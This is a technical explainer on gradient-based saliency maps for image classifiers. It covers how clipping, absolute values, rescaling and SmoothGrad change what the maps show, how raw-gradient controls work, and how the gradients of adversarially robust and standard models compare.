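# How Reliable Are Gradient-Based Saliency Maps? Clipping, Other Modifications and Raw-Gradient Controls

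## What a gradient saliency map is and what can alter it

In machine learning, a saliency map is an image that shows a score for how much each pixel of another image matters to a model's output. The model is typically a neural network that sorts photographs into classes. A gradient-based map takes each score from the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which measures how strongly a small change in the pixel would alter the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the method its usual form for image networks. Each map takes little computation because it needs only one backward pass through an existing network.

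Researchers use these maps to check whether a network relies on an object or its background, to look for faults, and to compare networks. The derivative usually goes through several processing steps before the picture is printed, and readers see only the final result. A striking pattern may therefore come from the model, the processing or the photograph itself.

### From pixels to logits and loss

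A digital image is a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the common 8-bit format, in which each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and a colour image has three grids, for red, green and blue. Work on saliency maps mostly uses a few public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. The 2013 competition version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

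An image classifier passes the pixel values through a series of layers. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and outputs a weighted sum at each position, so the kernel can respond to the same edge wherever it occurs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero. A pooling layer shrinks the grid of values by replacing each small window with one number, which is the largest value in max-pooling and the mean in average pooling. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

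The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities y that add up to 1:

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for an image with one correct class c is −log y_c, where y_c is the probability the network gives that class. This loss is zero when y_c is 1 and grows without limit as y_c approaches 0.

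### The input gradient

The input gradient ∇f(x) is the list of derivatives of an output f with respect to each pixel of the image x. It supplies a first-order approximation,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + d·∇f(x),

where d is a small change to the image. The dot means: multiply each pixel's change by that pixel's derivative, then add up the results.

For an image of three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.8, 0), the logit f(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 2 is 1.6 and its input gradient is (4, −3, 1). Brightening the first two pixels by 0.1 each changes the logit by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, to 1.7. The approximation is exact here because the function is linear and its gradient consists of its weights. Simonyan and colleagues start from this case, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, so they approximate it with the linear function that has the same value and gradient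 at one image. The resulting scores hold for that image and others very close to it.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. In training, this gives derivatives for the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. Each kind of layer has its own rule for passing the gradient back. A convolution layer convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped kernel. A ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends each window's gradient to the position that held the largest value and none to the others.

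Someone must also choose which output to differentiate. The class-score gradient is the input gradient of one class's logit, while the loss gradient is that of the training loss for the correct label. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between them:

∇L = Σ_i (y_i − t_i) ∇z_i,

where t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The loss gradient thus mixes the gradients of all the logits. With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, it reduces to −(1 − y₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂). The minus sign reflects that whatever favours the correct class lowers the loss. The factor 1 − y₁ is about 0.12 when the logits are 2 and 0, and about 0.00005 when they are 10 and 0. A confident correct prediction can therefore have a very faint loss gradient alongside a large class-score gradient.

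The loss gradient and the class-score gradient can also differ in pattern. Lerma and Lucas consider adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit. Softmax cancels the addition, so the probabilities and the loss gradient don't change, but the class-score gradient changes by the gradient of the added function. Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore have quite different class-score maps. For this reason Lerma and Lucas generally favour differentiating after the softmax, except in methods that work poorly when gradients vanish. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for a related task, generating an image typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure what raises a class's logit or what favours that class over its rivals.

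### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The loss gradient also serves to attack networks. An adversarial example is an image with a change so small that people hardly notice it, yet large enough to make the network misclassify the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the defence as a problem with two nested parts:

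min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and S for the set of allowed perturbations δ, often those that change no pixel by more than a limit ε. The inner part searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part trains the network on the perturbed images. This procedure, called adversarial training, produces a robust model, meaning one whose predictions seldom change under small worst-case perturbations. A standard model is trained on ordinary images.

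Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives an approximate answer to the inner part. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, according to the sign of the loss gradient, and then pulls any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge:

x^(t+1) = Π[ x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t)) ]

Π denotes this pulling back, which is called projection. The method increases the loss, but it is called descent because increasing the loss is equivalent to decreasing the negative loss.

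If no pixel may change by more than ε, a linear function can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives. For the three-pixel logit with ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 0.8. To first order, the same formula approximates the largest possible rise in the loss, so training that limits the worst-case loss also affects the loss gradient, which many saliency maps display.

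### From the network to the page

A saliency map depends first on whether the gradient is taken of a logit, a probability or the loss. Some methods then change the rules of the backward pass, so their result is no longer the derivative of the network. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative gradients at each ReLU. After the backward pass, a single map can be blurred or several maps can be averaged. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and the result can differ a good deal from the derivative at the image itself.

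A reason for multiplying the gradient by the input is that, in a linear model, the product is each pixel's contribution to the sum. But the multiplication also gives any pixel with a value of zero a score of zero, whatever its derivative, and it puts the outlines of the photograph directly into the map. The table shows the results of applying this multiplication and three display operations separately to the three-pixel gradient.

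| Operation | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw gradient) | (4, −3, 1) | Nothing |
| Multiply by the image (0.5, 0.8, 0) | (2, −2.4, 0) | The second pixel overtakes the first; the third disappears |
| Take absolute values | (4, 3, 1) | The direction of each effect disappears |
| Clip at −2 and 2 | (2, −2, 1) | The first two pixels become equally strong |
| Rescale from minimum–maximum to 0–1 | (1, 0, 0.57) | The overall magnitude disappears and zero moves to 0.43 |

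Rescaling also erases differences in magnitude between maps. A gradient of (0.04, −0.03, 0.01) would give the same last row of the table, though the function behind it is a hundred times less sensitive. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) proposes using one scaling value for a whole set of maps, so that equal shades stand for equal scores.

The last step is to assign colours to the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows maps both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. The position of zero matters in the second kind. According to *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for the heatmap software library Zennit, the default colours run from blue through white to red, with white at 0.5. Zero lies at 0.43 in the rescaled example, so a pixel with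 no influence would appear faintly blue on that scale.

Raw gradients are input gradients exactly as standard backpropagation gives them. Saliency maps were already modified in 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, kept only the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Later maps can go through more steps. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took absolute values of its brain-scan maps, blurred them with a 4 mm filter, divided each map by its 99th-percentile value, and then applied a range of cut-offs, the strictest of which kept only the top 1 per cent of scores.

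"Clipping" can also refer to a step in training a network. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, to stop a single training step from becoming destructively large. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, they shrink the whole vector to that length. This preserves the proportions between its values, whereas clipping each value separately can distort them. For example, a threshold of 2 on the length would turn (4, −3, 1) into roughly (1.57, −1.18, 0.39). Some training procedures do clip each value separately, so the two uses of the word can involve the same arithmetic. They differ in effect, because clipping during training influences the resulting network, while clipping a saliency map changes only the picture or a measurement made on it.

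### Three questions about a map

People often conflate three questions about saliency maps: whether the map shows the gradient, whether the gradient is free of patterns imposed by the architecture, and whether local sensitivity shows what the model uses.

Processing can change a saliency map so that it no longer shows the gradient, and comparing the map with the raw gradient can reveal whether this has happened. The network's architecture can also create patterns in an unprocessed map. Max-pooling, for instance, routes the gradient of each window to one position, so the layout of the windows can show up in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Such a pattern is part of the gradient itself, so undoing the display steps will not remove it.

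A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is separate from alignment with the image, which is how closely the map resembles the photograph or the features people notice in it. For example, a map can closely follow the outline of a dog and still misrepresent what made the network answer "dog".

Even an exact derivative can mislead, for example when a function saturates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a gradient map gives the only input a score of zero, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje,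 2017) describes a version with two inputs, both equal to 1, either of which is enough to keep the output at its maximum. The gradient is zero for both. Setting one of them to zero does not change the output either, so a test that deletes one pixel at a time would also miss them.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the one-variable example, the derivative is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. However, someone has to choose the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of scoring inputs relies on such assumptions and that researchers should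 report them with the heatmap.

### Raw-gradient controls

In a raw-gradient control, researchers repeat a measurement on raw gradients to check whether its conclusion depends on a modification. For example, Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, compared two robust models to find out which had loss gradients that aligned better with the images. For display, they clipped the map values at three standard deviations and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. They measured alignment on clipped maps, then repeated the evaluation on what they call raw gradients to rule out an influence of the clipping.

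They do not say whether the repeat also dropped the rescaling. This matters because a control tests only the steps it removes. Some steps can't be removed for certain measurements. For example, a program that expects pixel values between 0 and 1 may need rescaled input to work at all. Clipping did not create a conclusion that holds both with and without it, but a conclusion that holds only with clipping applies to the clipped maps and not to the gradients. The control does not detect a pooling pattern or a saturated input in either case, since both are already present in the raw gradient.

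## Capping and absolute values in the display of gradients: SmoothGrad

The raw gradient of a photograph classifier usually looks like scattered bright dots, roughly concentrated on the object but with many that seem random. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to reduce this visual noise and gave advice on displaying gradients. Their smoothing changes the quantity displayed, while the advice concerns how to convert its values into colours.

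### Why raw maps look noisy

Smilkov and colleagues considered two kinds of explanation for the noise in gradient maps. The map might be accurate, and the network might depend on pixels scattered across the image. Or the gradient at a single point might be a poor measure of importance. Saturation is one known reason for that, and they suggested that the derivative may also fluctuate sharply with changes to the image too small to see.

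ReLU networks are prone to such jumps. While each ReLU keeps either passing or blocking its input, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a change in the image switches a ReLU from one state to the other, the gradient jumps to a new value. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to make the derivatives vary smoothly.

To show the effect, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a single sample of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to an image. The original and final images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. At each step, they plotted the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient, to check whether any changes were large relative to the rest of the map. All three derivatives changed significantly.

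This plot covers one pixel along one random line, so it can't show how much of the noise in a typical map has this cause. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and acknowledged that smoothing might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting different textures differently. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient shattering as a known property of deep networks, in which gradients increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases.

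### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one image with an average over its neighbourhood:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M_c is the class-score gradient for class c, n is the number of noisy copies, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for MNIST. They express σ as a percentage of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value. On ImageNet, noise of 10 to 20 per cent gave a good balance between a clean map and recognisable structure, though the best level varied between images.

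The maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies averaged, so 50 copies reduce it to about 14 per cent of the spread among single maps. Halving that error takes 200 copies.

The recommended noise is visible as grain and, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, is 10 to 20 times as strong as the noise in the single-pixel experiment. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuations.

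Sarpong and Commey give a precise account of what the average means. Define a smoothed model whose output is the average output of the original over noisy copies of the image, f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. Under mild conditions, the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives:

∇f̃(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with its signs kept and an unlimited number of noisy copies of the input. It is the exact gradient of the smoothed model, which SmoothGrad estimates when it averages over 50 copies. The smoothed model may still behave differently from the original network.

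Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, noisy copies of the input fall equally often on the left, where the slope is −1, and on the right, where it is +1. The signed average is 0, which matches the slope of the smoothed function, since smoothing rounds the corner and leaves the curve level at that point. The average of the absolute slopes is 1.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values therefore matters, and two papers could both report "SmoothGrad with absolute values" but have computed different things. The formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages the gradients first, so taking absolute values afterwards removes the sign of the smoothed gradient and keeps its size. Sarpong and Commey's definition of SmoothGrad takes the absolute values before averaging.

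Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than raw gradients or integrated gradients, especially when the background was uniform. For pictures with two objects, they made a map for each class, rescaled both to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. The rescaling makes the colours of the result depend partly on each map's smallest and largest values. All these visual comparisons favour maps that align with the image, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

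Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with averaging gave the cleanest maps. Training with noise changes the network itself, so a SmoothGrad map can look clean because of the model, the averaging or both.

### Absolute values and the 99th percentile

Smilkov and colleagues say that whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient means that making the pixel whiter would support the class. In ImageNet photographs, the same object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings, so a ball would have negative gradients if it were dark on a bright background and positive ones if it were white on a dark background. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. This advice is about legibility, and later researchers have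 disputed whether the sign carries information about the model.

A few pixels can have gradients far larger than the rest. If the colour scale stretches to include them, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore recommend capping values at a fairly high level, and found the 99th percentile sufficient. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, this makes the top 500 or so pixels equally bright.

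### The arithmetic of clipping

Figures of robust models often use a different limit, three standard deviations. For example, suppose a map of 1,000 pixels has 499 values of +1, 499 of −1, one of +50 and one of −50. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is √(5,998/1,000), or about 2.45, so the limit is about 7.35.

| Raw value | Rescaled to 0–1 without clipping | After clipping | Clipped, then rescaled to 0–1 |
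|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | −7.35 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −1 | 0.43 |
| +1 | 0.51 | +1 | 0.57 |
| +50 | 1 | +7.35 | 1 |

Without clipping, the 998 ordinary pixels appear as two nearly identical greys, about 5 steps apart on a scale of 256 shades. Clipping widens the gap to about 35 steps, enough to reveal a pattern. The outliers are still pure black and pure white, but their values are now about 7 times as far from zero as an ordinary pixel's, down from 50 times.

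Dividing the absolute values in the same map by the largest one puts the ordinary pixels at 0.02, which gives the nearly black picture that Smilkov and colleagues warn about. The 99th percentile of the absolute values is 1, because only two pixels in 1,000 exceed it, so capping there makes the whole map white. Real gradients vary more than this, so a real map would keep some contrast.

The two limits also respond differently to larger outliers. If the outliers were ±500, the percentile limit would still be 1, but the three-standard-deviation limit would rise to about 67, and the ordinary pixels would again appear almost the same grey.

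The limit is calculated separately for each map, so the same rule can alter one model's gradients but not another's. Suppose the map above is map A, and a second map, B, has 900 pixels at ±1 and 100 at ±5, again with equal numbers of each sign. B has a standard deviation of 1.84 and a limit of 5.53, so clipping changes none of its values.

This can reverse a comparison. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their vector lengths. Suppose the reference is an image pattern of +1s and −1s. In A, 599 of the ordinary pixels and both outliers match the pattern's sign. In B, 60 per cent of the pixels in each group match.

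| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation limit | 7.35 | 5.53 |
| Pixels clipped | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity before clipping | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Cosine similarity after clipping | 0.20 | 0.15 |

B aligns better with the pattern before clipping, but A aligns better afterwards, although neither network has changed. The two outliers account for 83 per cent of A's squared length before clipping and about 10 per cent afterwards, so the ordinary pixels then affect the result far more. A raw-gradient control would show that clipping reversed the ranking.

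Clipping also affects structural similarity. This index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and it includes small constants that prevent division by zero. Suppose two maps like A have unrelated patterns of +1 and −1 in some window. With the usual constant for contrast and pattern (0.0009 for values between 0 and 1), the window scores about 0.82 if the maps are rescaled without clipping, because both are almost flat grey there, and about 0.09 if they are clipped first. Unclipped maps can therefore get a high similarity score only because outliers squeeze all the other values into a narrow range.

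Clipping affects rank correlation much less. Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order of the values, and clipping can create ties beyond the limit but never reverses the order of two pixels. It creates no ties in map A, so the coefficient stays the same. A 99th-percentile cap ties the top 1 per cent of pixels and preserves the order of the rest. Taking absolute values can reorder the entire map. For example, the −50 pixel moves from last place to joint first.

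### How processing changes scores in recent studies

Smilkov and colleagues had no known correct answer to check their maps against, but some recent benchmarks provide one. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, after removing the variation that each measurement shared with the rest of the brain. One network explained 74 per cent of the variation in the brightness of a brain structure called the pallidum, but none when the researchers blanked out the pallidum. A good map should therefore highlight the pallidum. Across eight such tasks, SmoothGrad placed the correct region among the top three in at least 99 per cent of cases.

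The researchers also scored each map by the share of its total that falls inside the correct region. Before computing this score, they removed values below a percentile cut-off, rather than capping high ones. They tried five cut-offs on brain scans and chose the strictest, the 99th percentile, because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. They chose the 95th for ImageNet photographs in the same way.

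A cut-off can change this score greatly. Suppose 10 pixels inside the region have the value 5 and 990 pixels outside it have the value 0.5. The region then holds 9 per cent of the total. Keeping only the top 1 per cent of pixels raises its share to 100 per cent, while capping all values at 2 lowers it to 4 per cent.

The neuroimaging researchers checked their shared cut-off by giving every method its own best cut-off for each task. Scores hardly changed, and the ranking of methods stayed consistent. This is good evidence that the shared cut-off did not favour one method, but both settings were favourable, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank with no cut-off.

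The study's comparison between brain scans and photographs is harder to interpret because the researchers processed the gradients differently for each. They took absolute values for the scans, but for the ImageNet photographs they summed the colour channels and discarded negative totals. SmoothGrad did best on the scans and less well on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the two kinds of image. The processing may explain part of the weaker ImageNet result, since Smilkov and colleagues had found absolute values clearer on ImageNet.

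Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested absolute values directly in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained networks with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network choose a target class whenever a trigger pattern is present. A map for the target class should highlight the trigger. They took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the trigger contains, replaced them with the corresponding pixels of the clean image, and measured how often the network still chose the target class. They also measured how much of the trigger the map highlighted.

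On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic-sign photographs, all three gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, did better with absolute values. Results for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late convolution layer, hardly changed. Those for integrated gradients and its relatives varied with the dataset.

This is probably because a pixel can be essential to the trigger and still have a negative derivative, which means only that brightening it further would lower the target score. A signed ranking puts such a pixel last. The test measures how well a map identifies the pixels that matter, so it favours absolute values but doesn't show whether the signs are informative.

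Absolute values did badly in one part of a study of heart recordings. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify electrocardiograms as normal or abnormal. They scored every moment in each recording's twelve traces, called leads, then added the scores across leads to colour a three-dimensional path of the heart's electrical activity. They compared the results with segments that two experts had marked as important in 20 cases.

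| Processing | Spearman correlation, scores added across leads | Spearman correlation, separate leads |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled, signs kept | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Positive scores only | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Absolute values | −0.07 | 0.18 |

Taking absolute values of the combined scores reduced the correlation from 0.22 to −0.07, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.18 to 0.08, so no agreement with the experts remained. For the separate leads, absolute values gave the highest correlation. The difference may be because adding the leads cancels conflicting scores, and the remaining sign more reliably indicates which diagnosis the evidence supports.

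The first column gives the cleaner comparison because Dobiczek and colleagues used integrated gradients in every row. In the second column, the best method was integrated gradients for absolute values and the related Gradient SHAP for the other two rows, so the effect of processing can't be separated from the effect of the method. Neither method displays the raw gradient. The study is also small, but it shows that the best treatment of signs can change within a single dataset.

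Benchmarks that compare many methods tend to need one rule for processing all the maps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight image networks. They took absolute values of every map and rescaled it to between 0 and 1, so that differences in scale would not affect the scores. As a result, the scores cannot reflect whether a method gets the signs right. The backdoor results also suggest that such a rule suits gradient methods better than some of the other methods.

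In their results, SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient depends heavily on the score used. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object in 82 per cent of images for the plain gradient and 97 per cent for SmoothGrad. The share of the map's total inside the object's exact outline barely differed, at 44 per cent for the plain gradient and 46 per cent for SmoothGrad, compared with 18 per cent for a random map.

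### A checklist for reporting

To make such choices visible, Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey classifies methods by five decisions: what counts as the absence of a feature, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between reference and input, which neighbourhood of altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through a network. Not every method involves all five. Integrated gradients, for instance, needs a reference and a path. Occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records the change in output, needs a rule for altering inputs.

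The survey turns this scheme into a ten-item checklist:

| Items | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| R1–R3 | The model and the output explained; the unit scored, such as pixels or regions, and any display processing; the reference input |
| R4–R7 | How features are removed or altered; the path or sampling plan; the mathematical properties that hold; the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error |
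| R8–R10 | A check that the map depends on the model or the training data; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known ways the method can fail in that setting |

Item R2, which covers the processing steps in this section, is a check on whether scores are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard.

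R2 as worded would not be enough to reproduce a map, because it doesn't require the order of the steps, the numerical limit, or whether the limit comes from each map or from a whole set. A usable entry for SmoothGrad might read: "50 copies with 15 per cent noise; signed gradients averaged, then absolute values; each map capped at its own 99th percentile and divided by that value." Sarpong and Commey's own example for an image classifier lists only the unit (pixels) under R2 and does not mention display processing.

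## Gradients of robust and standard models compared by eye

SmoothGrad reduces noise in the saliency map of an already trained network. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training gives clean gradients without any smoothing. In their pictures, the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice in an image, while those of standard networks looked like noise. Researchers later called this property perceptually aligned gradients, and some take it as a sign that robust models are easier to interpret.

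### The 2018 display

Tsipras and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet that merges related classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. For each dataset, they compared a standard network with networks trained against PGD attacks. Some attacks could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount (4/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10). Others had a limit on the length of the whole perturbation, treated as a vector.

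For MNIST, they coloured positive gradients blue and negative ones red. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they clipped the gradients to within three standard deviations of their mean and rescaled them to the range 0 to 1. They stressed that they applied no other preprocessing.

Clipping and rescaling never reverse the order of two pixel values, so they can't have produced the outlines, and the contrast in the pictures is probably a real difference between the gradients. But Tsipras and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, without scoring it, and called these experiments exploratory.

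A second set of pictures supports the same conclusion without relying on the display rule. Each picture starts as a test image, which PGD changes to raise the loss, with a much larger limit on the change than in training. The result often looked like an example of another class for robust models, but like a noisy copy of the original for standard models. These are ordinary images, so they can be shown without clipping a gradient, but each one combines many gradients and doesn't show what any single gradient looks like.

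### A comparison from 2017

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already trained small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They thought noisy gradients might be a fault of the network, related to its vulnerability to attack. If so, methods such as SmoothGrad could hide a real sensitivity to background pixels.

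Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients of the penalised networks easier to interpret than those of standard networks, but said they could not make a quantitative claim. In their pictures, adversarial training made the gradients only slightly easier to interpret. They used a weaker form of it than Tsipras and colleagues, with a single attack step per image and a mixture of ordinary and perturbed examples, which may explain why they saw less improvement. The gradients of their adversarially trained networks were also about as large as those of standard networks. The two papers also showed gradients of different quantities. Ross and Doshi-Velez differentiated a measure of how far the prediction is from assigning equal probability to every class, which doesn't involve the correct label.

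They asked eleven people to name the digits in images that an attack had altered to fool a network, but did not ask them to judge gradients. On MNIST, the participants chose the attack's target digit as the most plausible answer for 16 per cent of images made with the penalised network and 2 per cent of those made with a standard one. The test did not include adversarially trained networks.

### Gradient magnitude

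Rescaling each map separately hides one of the largest differences between robust and standard models, the magnitude of their gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the L1 norm of the loss gradients of publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives, and it limits the effect of a small attack on every pixel.

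| Architecture | Mean L1 norm, standard model | Mean L1 norm, robust model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 71 |

Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In their own figure, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also rescaled each gradient to between 0 and 1 but printed its norm in the corner, so a reader can see both the pattern and the size.

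They then tested whether a small gradient norm causes robustness or only results from it. They trained a Swin-B network on unperturbed photographs only, with a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm. It classified 51.6 per cent of images correctly under a strong set of attacks, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training and none for ordinary training. The method depended on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs, whose gradients change abruptly, reached only 6.8 per cent with the penalty, but 30 per cent when the ReLUs were replaced with a smooth alternative.

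But a small gradient does not prove that a model is robust. Dividing every logit by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the class-score gradients 100 times smaller. Ross and Doshi-Velez found an example in defensive distillation, which trains a network a second time on its own softened probabilities. The distilled networks' predictions became so confident that their loss gradients often vanished. Attacks that followed those gradients then left the image unchanged, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled ones.

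The loss gradient's norm separates these robust and standard models on average, but a faint gradient on one photograph may just mean that the network is very confident. An attack on the standard ResNet-50 in the table failed on about 0.25 per cent of photographs, and the mean norm on those was only 0.03, far below the robust model's average.

### Measuring alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, related alignment to the distance between an image and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a linear model the relation is exact. Suppose the model chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, and the distance from x to the boundary is

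|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of length 10, a cosine of 0.1 gives a distance of 1 and a cosine of 0.3 gives a distance of 3. The model whose gradient looks more like the image therefore needs a larger perturbation to change its answer. The length of w cancels out, so rescaling the map does no harm here. In a deep network the gradient varies from place to place, and the relation is looser.

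Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead measured how well gradients align with edges. They computed the strength of the local brightness change at each pixel and correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of the gradient's absolute value. Multiplying a map by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the correlation doesn't depend on the map's overall scale. The procedure involves no clipping, but taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign.

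| Training of Swin-B | Correlation of loss gradient with edges | Correlation of saliency map with edges | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0% |
| Penalty on gradient norm | +0.57 | +0.56 | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | +0.57 | +0.56 | 56.2% |
| Reward for following edges | +0.39 | +0.61 | 35.0% |

Each pixel's saliency in this table is the largest absolute gradient of the class score across the colour channels. The measurements confirm the visual claim for this architecture. The standard model's correlation is negative, which means that its gradient tends to be stronger in flat regions than at edges. This pattern is easy to mistake for noise, but noise unrelated to the photograph would give a correlation near zero.

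The last row comes from a network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained to align its class-score gradients with image edges, without directly penalizing the gradients' size. This training gave the network considerable robustness, so alignment is more than a by-product of robustness. However, the network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, even though its saliency maps followed edges more closely, so judging the two by alignment would give the wrong order of robustness.

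### Stability under noise

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested whether gradients stay the same when the image changes slightly. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 1,735 photographs that all four models classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed a gradient map, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the image, computed the map again and compared the two maps.

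By Spearman's rank correlation, the maps of the robust models were on average about 36 times as similar as those of the standard models. The ratio is so large partly because the standard models' average correlation was close to zero. It must have been less than 0.03, since no correlation can exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which leaves the rank correlation unchanged. The robust models' maps were also more similar by the other two measures they used.

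This result suggests that a robust model's map may describe more of the model's behaviour than a standard model's map, even though each is an exact derivative at its own image. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes to an image, and if it is nearly the same at neighbouring images, the prediction should hold for larger changes too.

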